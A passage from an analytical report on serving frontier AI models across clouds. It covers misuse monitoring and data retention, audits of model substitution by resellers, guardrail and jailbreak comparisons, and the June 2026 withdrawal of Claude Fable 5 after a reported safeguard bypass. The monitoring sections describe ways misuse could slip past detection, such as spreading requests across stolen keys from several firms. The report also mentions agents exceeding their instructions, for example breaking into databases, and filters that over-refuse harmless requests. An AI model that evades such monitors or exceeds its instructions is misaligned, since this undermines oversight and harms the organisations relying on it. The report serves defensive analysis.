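Microsoft's customers have the least convenient arrangement, because Anthropic applies the retention setting to an entire Azure subscription. A firm that wants Fable for one team needs a second subscription to keep zero retention for everyone else. On Google's own service, as on Bedrock, the stored data stays with the cloud company.

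Where Anthropic holds the data, it lets only a small group of approved reviewers read it and records each access in a log they cannot alter. Its promises to customers about this access have become weaker, though its practice may not have changed. In June, Anthropic wrote that employees could read a conversation only if its systems flagged it "for potential serious harm" or the customer asked in writing. It now gives flagging for "potential harm" as one example of when human review can happen. Anthropic has also dropped a statement that the reviewers' software prevents copying and downloading.

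### Storing the logs with the customer

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system meant to keep monitoring for misuse while leaving the data with the customer. The company had consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, helped define what such a bank would need. Their questions included who holds the encryption keys and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

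The system is now in public beta. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23, and *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) described the beta the next day. It works on the Claude Platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Microsoft's customers do not have it yet, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

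When a customer uses the system, the provider moves prompts and outputs to storage that the customer controls, such as Amazon S3, and keeps no copy. The customer can encrypt the data with its own keys. An automated monitor then checks a rolling window of this traffic for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, signs that somebody is using a stolen key, and agents that exceed their instructions, for example by breaking into an internal database. AWS and Google run the monitor on the services they operate, and Anthropic runs it elsewhere.

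If the monitor finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team to collect. The case contains no prompts or responses, so the team presumably has to find the conversations in the customer's own records. The team then decides what to do. No employee of Anthropic or the cloud company reads the conversations.

The chief information security officer of Wells Fargo, one of the banks in the group, said that this division gave the bank "exactly what we asked for". Anthropic chose which comments to publish, and Help Net Security points out that the customers Anthropic consulted were large, self-selected buyers. Their approval is good evidence that the design suits big banks, but not that it suits small hospitals or law firms. Customers also have to qualify for access. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that completing the application form does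 not guarantee access, but does not explain who is eligible.

Anthropic overstated the system's privacy when it advertised "complete privacy (the same as a zero data retention policy)". Under zero retention no copy is stored, but this system requires customers to store data for Anthropic's systems to monitor, as The Stack noted in September. A thief could steal that data, or a court could demand it from the customer. Anthropic's general right to keep flagged conversations for two years also seems to conflict with its promise to keep no copies under this system, and a bank would need to know which applies.

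OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, calls the policy Private Safety Processing and suggests asking any AI provider where it stores private data, how long it keeps the data and what it does with it. Customers now know where Anthropic's system stores their data, but not how long it keeps the data, because Anthropic did not give the length of the rolling window when it announced the system.

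Anthropic does not charge for the system, but customers pay their cloud company to store and read the data. For text, this should be cheap. A billion tokens take up roughly four gigabytes, which cloud companies typically store for less than a dollar a month. By comparison, a billion input tokens cost $10,000 at Fable 5's launch price. The loss of features may be a bigger drawback. On Anthropic's own API, customers who use the system cannot submit large batches of requests for later processing or run Anthropic's managed agents. If they use their own encryption keys, they also cannot make a Covered Model return its answers in a guaranteed format, which many programs rely on.

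### Customers with no stored traffic until the end of 2026

Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 while it built the new system. On Bedrock, AWS set this exemption to end on December 31, 2026. So for up to four months, there may be no stored traffic from some of the models' largest users to check for misuse.

The classifiers still checked each request during this time, so some protection remained. But Anthropic had justified the 30-day rule by arguing that it was "not sufficient" to analyse interactions separately and then discard them. It accepted that weakness for the exempt customers, presumably because they would otherwise not use the models.

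The risk of deliberate misuse is probably small, since Anthropic knows who these customers are and a bank has little reason to attack other companies. Stolen keys make the exemption harder to justify. Anthropic itself says that misuse involving the theft of business customers' credentials is difficult to detect without watching traffic over time. A thief with an exempt bank's key could use Fable without leaving a record at AWS or Anthropic, although the bank might keep its own logs.

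Anthropic's verification programme has so far accepted only exempt customers on Bedrock, so the least restricted version of Mythos has gone to organisations whose traffic AWS does not keep. Anthropic vets these organisations carefully, but vetting cannot detect a key stolen after approval.

From January, AWS plans to keep all Fable traffic from these customers for up to 30 days. Customers that have set up their own storage by then can hold the data themselves. Others will presumably have to let AWS store it or stop using the models.

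### When customers review their own alerts

A customer's own staff are in some ways better judges of an alert than Anthropic's reviewers would be. If the monitor flags someone at a bank for writing exploits, the bank's security team can ask within minutes whether this is an authorised test, while an outsider who reads only the conversation may never find out.

But somebody has to review the alerts, and most may be false. Suppose a bank's employees and programs have 200,000 sessions with the model each month, of which two are malicious. If the monitor catches both and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the security team receives about 202 alerts, 99% of them false. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours a month. A large bank has the staff for this, but a small firm might start closing alerts unread.

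Self-review also fails if the person who receives the warnings is responsible for the misuse. A front company that passed the eligibility check would receive the warnings about its own misuse, and so would a dishonest member of a genuine firm's security team. Anthropic's announcement does not make clear whether Anthropic learns that an alert exists or what it does if a customer ignores one. If it doesn't at least learn of the alert, it has to rely on the classifiers that check each request to stop such misuse.

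When Anthropic's staff read a flagged conversation and find a new jailbreak, they can fix the classifier for all customers. Other customers lose this benefit under the new system because staff cannot read the conversation and Anthropic has promised not to train its models or classifiers on the data. A bank that discovers a new attack can still report it, but it may be reluctant to share the details of a security failure.

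Storing each customer's data separately could also make it harder to recognise an attack that involves several companies. Anthropic says effective detection means comparing traffic "across time and accounts", but does not specify whether the new monitor compares one customer's accounts with another's. If it does not, an attacker with stolen keys from five companies could send two of the ten suspicious requests through each. On the earlier assumptions, each company would see less than a 0.1% chance that the account belonged to an attacker, whereas all ten requests together would raise the chance to 86%.

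## Measurements comparing the same model across providers

Documents can tell a customer who runs a model, but finding out how the service behaves requires sending it real requests. Researchers have tested dozens of endpoints this way since 2024 and have often found that models sold under the same name behave differently at different sellers. Most of these results concern open-weight models and unofficial resellers, so they are only indirect evidence about Claude or GPT models on the largest clouds.

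### Why two copies can behave differently

A provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. The model then needs less memory, but its answers change. Chips and software also affect the answers because they round the results of the model's calculations differently. Providers can also choose the wrong values for settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary.

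Other differences come from outside the model. A provider may add instructions that the customer never sees, or a filter that blocks some requests. It may also advertise an expensive model and run a cheaper one. Only the last practice is plainly dishonest, but a customer may find it hard to tell apart from the others.

### Testing whether two sets of answers match

A model usually answers the same prompt differently each time, so auditors use a two-sample test, which compares many answers from a provider's endpoint with many from a reference copy they trust. The reference can be open weights that they run themselves or the developer's own service.

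1. Send the same prompts, with the same settings, many times to both.
2. Calculate a number for how far apart the two sets of answers are.
3. Mix all the answers together, deal them at random into two new sets and recalculate the number. Repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the random sets are at least as far apart as the real ones. If this rarely happens, the two sets probably did not come from the same distribution.

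Suppose an auditor asks each service 50 times to choose a colour.

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference copy | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Endpoint | 18 | 17 | 15 |

If both services behaved identically, the best estimate for each would be 24 blue, 16 green and 10 red. The chi-squared statistic is a standard measure of how far the actual counts are from these estimates. It is calculated by squaring each gap, dividing by the estimate and adding up the results: 2 × (6²/24 + 1²/16 + 5²/10) = 8.1. If the services were identical, chance would produce a figure at least that large about 2% of the time. Using the usual 5% threshold, the auditor would conclude that the services differ, but the test would not explain why. The same percentages from a fifth as many answers would be very little evidence of a difference, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 44% of the time.

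Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use questions much like this one in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* Their audit sends five prompts 50 times each and costs less than five cents. They tested it on 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models they studied most closely, it was correct more than 99.5% of the time. But hidden instructions or changed settings could also make it flag a seller that was running the right model.

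Long answers almost never match exactly, so auditors need another measure of distance. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The distance is the average count for pairs within the reference set, plus the average for pairs within the endpoint's set, minus twice the average for pairs with one answer from each set. If those averages were 12, 14 and 9, the distance would be 12 + 14 − 18 = 8. For two identical services, it would be close to zero.

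### Audits of companies that host Llama

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied this test to 31 endpoints for four of Meta's open-weight Llama models, using Meta's published weights as the reference. Eleven of the endpoints failed.

| Provider | Llama models tested | Models that differed from Meta's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
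| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure AI Studio | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together AI | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Chance cannot explain this many failures, since a 1% limit on the false-alarm rate would produce fewer than one false alarm on average in 31 tests. Some differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's copy of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. When prompted to continue a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's copy gave the same publisher and year in all three published samples, while Meta's weights gave different details each time. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter a model's answers.

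Liang co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication, and the code and data are public. The age of the results is a bigger limitation, because providers change their services often. The Bedrock failures were measured on Llama in 2024, so they are not evidence about Claude in 2026.

Later work showed that the test can miss altered models and flag unaltered ones. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, it typically detected 77% of altered models with about ten answers per prompt. But *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that it detected fewer than 20% of quantized copies of smaller models, and usually close to 5%, about the same rate at which a test with a 5% false-positive limit would flag unaltered models. Software differences could also make two unaltered copies of a model look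 different.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) ran the test on services that used the right model but had different instructions, settings or background documents. The test raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. It correctly detected that the answers had changed, but a customer who took the result as proof of a swapped model would have accused an honest provider.

### How Moonshot checks its hosts

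Many companies sell access to Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi models. After complaints that Kimi K2 worked badly on some of these providers, Moonshot began testing them itself. It focuses on tool calls (also known as function calls) because one malformed call can stop an agent.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests and measures how closely the host's copy of the model agrees with Moonshot's own service about when to call a tool. It also measures what share of the calls follow the required format. For Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot's service agrees with itself only about 76% of the time about when to call a tool, so the company accepts any tool-call agreement above 73%.

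In November 2025, 100% of the tool calls from Moonshot's own copy of that model were correctly formatted, compared with 86% from Google's Vertex AI and 85% from Together AI. The copy hosted by Chutes made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 for Moonshot's. An earlier Kimi model made about half as many calls when hosted by Nebius as it did on Moonshot's service.

The results suggest faulty software more than deliberate cheating. On the earlier model, four hosts scored between 72% and 73% for format. Moonshot separately tested SGLang, a free program for running models, and its score was almost the same, so they probably shared a fault. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post about running Kimi K2 on another free program, advises using copies of the model with updated chat templates, which convert a conversation into the format the model expects.

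Moonshot has since widened its checks to images, long answers and programming. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the early complaints to wrong settings, but also reports widespread gaps between other hosts and the official service. Moonshot stands to gain from such findings because it competes with these hosts and uses its own service as the standard. It has published its tools and half of its tool-call tests, so a host can dispute a bad score.

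### Unofficial resellers

Some resellers offer Claude, GPT or Gemini models at a discount, or in countries where the developers do not sell them, without revealing where they get access. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The study tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven endpoints did not match the model advertised. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini, for example, looked like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

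Customers may not notice a swap like that. Qwen scored 42.9% on a set of hard science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.6%. The gap was wider in competition mathematics, where Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini 14.4%.

The figure of 11 may be too high. Four of the mismatches pointed to a newer or larger model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to do that. Zhang and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of only 3% for LLMmap on services they had set up themselves, but when Fang and colleagues tried it, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 endpoints that served the advertised model.

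Even a correctly identified model could behave differently through a reseller. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly at all three resellers, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 84% on Google's service. The cause is unknown. Under one kind of jailbreak, an automated judge scored the model's answers 0.90 for harmfulness on Google's service and about 0.67 through the resellers, so a test through the resellers would have overstated the strength of Gemini's safeguards.

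Fang and colleagues designed a test that is less sensitive to settings. They ask a model for obscure numerical facts and keep the questions that it answers the same way every time, even if the answer is wrong. Another model is unlikely to repeat the same mistakes. In laboratory trials, the test detected all 155 model swaps that could have saved a reseller money or trouble, and it raised no false alarms on 16 endpoints that served the advertised model.

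They then tested 28 endpoints on six resale platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude. On one platform, answers from Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference 48% of the time, whereas the reference's own answers disagreed with each other 4% of the time. A low price was a useful warning sign. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

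The audit of resellers used Bedrock's copy of Opus 4.6 and Google's copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 as references. It therefore assumed that both clouds served the genuine models and did not test whether they matched Anthropic's own service.

### Claude's faults in August and September 2025

The best figures on how one closed model varied between official platforms come from its developer, Anthropic. The company published *A postmortem of three recent issues* in September 2025, after weeks of complaints about Claude's answers. Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the faults affected each platform differently.

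| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google's Vertex AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests went to servers meant for very long ones | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5, and 16% in the worst hour on August 31 | At most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests | Less than 0.0004% of requests |
| A wrong setting made unlikely tokens appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4 and 4.1 on August 25–28, Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2 | Not affected | Not affected |
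| A software fault sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Not affected | Not affected |

The faults affected direct customers most, so the developer's own service was not the safest choice. The averages understate how badly the first fault affected some people, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted.

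Anthropic's routine tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the faulty conversations. When Anthropic published its account, it had fixed the routing on its own service and on Google's, but not yet on Bedrock. A repair to a safety classifier could also reach some platforms later than others, although none of these faults involved a safeguard.

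An outside audit would probably have missed the problem on Bedrock. If 0.18% of requests go wrong, an audit of 250 requests has a 64% chance of including no faulty ones. In simulations by Fang and colleagues, their test reliably detected that a different model was answering some of the requests only when it answered at least 15% of them. For some pairs of models, it had to answer more than half.

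### Filters on three clouds

Two clouds can run the same model and still treat a request differently because of the optional filters they sell to customers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared three large, unnamed clouds in early 2025 in *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* It put the same model behind each cloud's filters, set the filters to their strictest level, and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 known jailbreaks.

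| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that the prompt filter missed, out of 123 | 58 | 11 | 9 |
| Harmless prompts that the prompt filter blocked, out of 1,000 | 1 | 6 | 131 |
| Harmful answers that got through with only the answer filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Platform 3 caught only two more jailbreaks than Platform 2, but it blocked 131 harmless prompts, 125 more than Platform 2 did. Of those 131 prompts, 95 were mathematics questions. Most of the jailbreaks that got past the filters used role play. Because of its training, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks on every platform, more than any answer filter stopped.

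Palo Alto Networks sells products that compete with or add to these filters, so it benefits if customers think the clouds' own filters are weak. Unit 42 also reports Platform 1's misses inconsistently, giving 51 in a later table. Platform 1 still differs greatly from the other two with either number. But customers can't use the results to choose a cloud without knowing which cloud each platform is.

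### Refusal rates for Fable, Astra and Gemini

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often Claude Fable, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 refuses the same requests on different platforms. Therefore, only the companies' documents address whether the models' safeguards work equally well everywhere.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the same model across providers. It sent 141 questions about protein design to 19 earlier models through Anthropic's own service, Bedrock and OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The paper attributes the Claude models' many refusals mainly to the service rather than the weights, because 99.8% of those refusals had the same stated reason. This is plausible, since Anthropic runs classifiers alongside its models. But the paper reports one refusal rate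 for each model, not a separate rate for each service used to reach it, so it can't separate the two causes.

The audits of model identity can't settle the question either, because a request to pick a colour or recall an obscure fact doesn't trigger a safety classifier. An endpoint could run the right weights with no classifier and still pass. A match does suggest the trained refusals are intact, since retraining a model to remove them would probably change its other answers too. Gao and colleagues could usually detect that a Llama model had been retrained on computer code, even when they tested it only on encyclopedia text.

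A direct test would be cheap. Suppose Fable refused 5% of a set of harmless security questions on Anthropic's service and 8% on Bedrock. About 1,060 questions on each platform would give a tester an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each question and each answer were 500 tokens long, the test would cost about $32 per platform at Fable 5's launch price. The tester would have to leave automatic fallback off and choose questions close enough to the classifiers' limits to trigger some blocks without getting the account suspended.

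## Case report: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, customers on every platform lost access to Claude Fable 5 in a single evening, whereas Claude's faults in 2025 had affected each platform to a different degree. Amazon researchers had reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government responded by barring foreign nationals from using it. While the model was unavailable, the parties argued more about how much danger it added than about what it had produced. Anthropic brought it back less than three weeks after the withdrawal, with a stricter classifier.

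### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. AWS sold it from that day through Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud, and Microsoft announced it for Foundry. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and met no objection.

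SecurityWeek reported that the first public claim of a jailbreak came within days and that Anthropic disputed it. Anthropic wrote on June 12 that the potential jailbreaks people had shown it produced either harmless answers or minor findings that gave no help specific to a Mythos-class model.

Amazon's researchers were testing the safeguards too. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the events that followed, using interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. The researchers found a bypass, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call arranged to discuss something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy did so that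 day, adding that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

The contact was less accidental in Axios' account, which said that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. Axios also reported that at least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning, but did not name them or say what they had found.

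Two anonymous sources gave conflicting accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both sources had reason to make the other side look unreasonable.

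The written order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Herrera and Nolan report that the order threatened criminal and civil penalties. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

American users also lost access, although the order did not mention them. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order covered many of Anthropic's customers there and some of its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

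Any provider would have found it hard to check users' nationality, because a business account can serve thousands of people and the provider would have needed to know the citizenship of each one. The photo identification that developers ask for in their verification programmes would not always have been enough, since a driving licence does not prove citizenship.

### Why Amazon's role is hard to judge

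Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, sold its models and belonged to Project Glasswing. It stood to lose money if Fable 5 was withdrawn, so it is less likely to have invented or exaggerated the problem for commercial gain. But Amazon also sells cloud services to governments and banks, and would have faced serious questions if it had found a weakness and kept quiet.

Amazon has said almost nothing about its reasons. Its spokesperson told reporters that "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that the company does not discuss such conversations. Three days after the order, *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reported that it was still unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. It is also unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

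Most public information about the report's contents comes from Anthropic and from a researcher to whom Anthropic showed it. Anthropic had an interest in making the bypass sound minor, but it later reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, either of which could have contradicted a false summary.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on X on June 13. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's claim that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted abilities of Mythos. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, and the administration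 then issued the order "reluctantly".

Sacks thought Anthropic was contradicting itself by first promoting Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation and then playing down what NewKerala (2026) quotes him as calling "a jailbreak allowing operability of a cyber weapon". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it worked on a fix.

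One official also responded to the argument that other models could do the same things, telling Axios that the administration did not regard those models as national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On this view, a way past Fable 5's safeguards was more worrying than the same behaviour in a weaker model because it could give users access to greater capabilities.

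The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of them was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

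Semafor separately reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in its conversations with the company about the jailbreak.

Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order. The public evidence does not settle whether the order was aimed at Anthropic in particular or reflected extreme caution about national security. In a comment reproduced on the blog thezvi, Dean Ball, who had earlier worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, wrote that he couldn't tell which it was.

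### Anthropic's case

Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei told officials the bypass found by Amazon's researchers was narrow and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic described a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor flaws that were already known. The company wrote that withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people for this reason would set a standard that "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

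Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* that, in its tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic named could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, inexpensive model. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only requests that were probably harmless, which the safeguards blocked as a safety margin.

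These tests are good evidence that Amazon's findings did not depend on Mythos-level ability, but weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless, partly because Anthropic published no success rates. Suppose Fable 5 finds a certain kind of flaw in nine attempts out of ten and a weaker model in one out of ten. Both models can find it, but an attacker who checks 100 vulnerable programs once each would find about 90 flaws with Fable 5 and 10 with the weaker model. Running the weaker model 20 times on each program would bring its total to about 88, but would take 2,000 runs instead of 100.

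Anthropic's comparison also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it could not show what the same method might have uncovered in other software. This was the main point of disagreement, because Anthropic judged the bypass by what the researchers had obtained, while officials worried about what others might obtain from the same model.

The exploit code also does not fit easily with Anthropic's account. Anthropic did not mention the code on June 12, and its list of restricted uses, published in July, puts writing exploits in the high-risk category that Fable 5 is supposed to block, not in the safety margin. The two positions may be compatible, since code that proves a flaw exists can fall far short of a usable attack, but Anthropic did not explain how it had classified this example.

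### What outside researchers thought

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a former government adviser, is the only outside researcher known to have read Amazon's report and commented on it in detail. She told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the report justified. In her view, the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. Anthropic had asked for her review, but she gave her name and reasoning, so her claims are easier to assess than the anonymous ones on both sides. Her involvement did not calm the dispute. Kahn relays an Axios report that the administration regarded her as a partisan Democrat and that Anthropic's choice of her may have made matters worse.

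About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised the letter, and its signatories included employees of Google, Nvidia and Adobe. They argued that the order took a valuable tool from defenders while Chinese models were improving quickly. They also wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks".

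That last claim is easier to defend for the behaviour in Amazon's report than for Mythos as a whole. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Kahn points out that Mythos was the first model to complete both simulated networks that UK AISI uses to test hacking ability, and that the bypass did not unlock this kind of long, independent attack. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* says the bypass drew out dual-use abilities that Fable 5 is not supposed to provide, a description both camps could probably accept.

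Lawyers also questioned whether the order was legal. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". Congress did not design the powers behind the order for a publicly available service whose users exchange text with a model but never receive the model itself. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech in some cases. No court ruled on the order before the government lifted it.

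### The settlement

Anthropic's engineers flew to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26 it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected US organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes these as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, and Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) puts their number at roughly 100. Mythos 5 came back first because the government could approve its users by name. On June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models.

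In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 through export controls, although the government could have built on a newer policy, the Executive Order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The president had signed the order on June 2, a week before Fable 5's launch. It set up a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic said it had spent ten weeks working with officials on the approach behind the order.

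*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank CNAS published four days before the controls ended, argued that the government still had no standing procedure for jailbreaks. It recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack, try it on competing models and then choose a proportionate response. Withdrawing a model would be the last of several options, after repairing the safeguards or limiting access to people with verified identities. Such a procedure would have addressed the biggest gap in this case, which was that the only published comparison with other models came from the company under investigation.

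### What the new classifier cost

To fix the problem, Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier on the behaviour Amazon had reported. The company says the new version blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the model's answers in the remaining cases are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

Anthropic did not publish the number of attempts behind that figure. A tester who saw no failures would need about 299 attempts to be 95% confident that the classifier blocks more than 99% of them. The figure also covers only one technique. It does not measure how well the classifier handles variations, which an attacker would try after learning that Anthropic had blocked the original.

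Moussouris had predicted that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the first part, if Anthropic's figure is correct, but right about the trade-off. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. It did not say how many more, so customers could not tell whether the change would interrupt one programming task in 1,000 or one in 20.

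*Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained within days that Fable 5 had become more restrictive about coding and refused basic questions in biology. The site discloses that its founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board. The coding complaints match Anthropic's earlier warning. The biology complaints probably have another cause, since Anthropic had blocked almost all biology questions from the start and said it had retrained only the cybersecurity classifier.

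### When access came back on each platform

Anthropic said on June 30 that it would restore Fable 5 to its own products the next day and to cloud platforms "as quickly as possible". The model returned to at least one cloud platform without delay.

| Product | When Fable 5 returned |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own apps and API | July 1 |
| Amazon Bedrock | By 06:50 UTC on July 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | July 1 |
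| Google Cloud | Soon after July 1; exact date not published |
| Microsoft Foundry | Soon after July 1; exact date not published |

The Bedrock time comes from *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a test by Classmethod, a Japanese company that resells Claude. Classmethod got an answer from Fable 5 through Bedrock in the middle of the night, New York time. Bedrock listed the model in five regions, up from two in June, but no longer in Stockholm, one of the original two. Requests through Bedrock's worldwide routing option failed, and another Bedrock endpoint returned an error indicating that the model did not exist, so some customers' programs could not use Fable 5 that morning.

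traeai (2026) reproduces GitHub's announcement of July 1 that the model was back in Copilot, its programming assistant. At around the same time, Google Cloud told developers that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record the model's launch on June 9 but neither its suspension nor its return. A customer who relied on those notes to explain a failure in June would have found nothing.

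It is also unclear whether the cloud platforms received the new classifier at the same time as the model. Classmethod lists the classifier among the changes on Bedrock, but its source was Anthropic's announcement, and its own test only asked the model to identify itself. AWS runs Fable 5 on Bedrock and Google runs one of the versions on its cloud, so each had to install the update. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic built the classifier, so it probably expected the cloud platforms to use it, but neither company appears to have published a test showing that the classifier worked on its platform.

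### Why a second platform did not help

A firm can protect itself against an ordinary breakdown by arranging access through more than one provider. On July 29, for example, a problem at an outside supplier caused up to 21% of requests to Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot to fail over about two hours. GitHub said in *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) that it was adding a spare endpoint to reduce the effect of similar problems.

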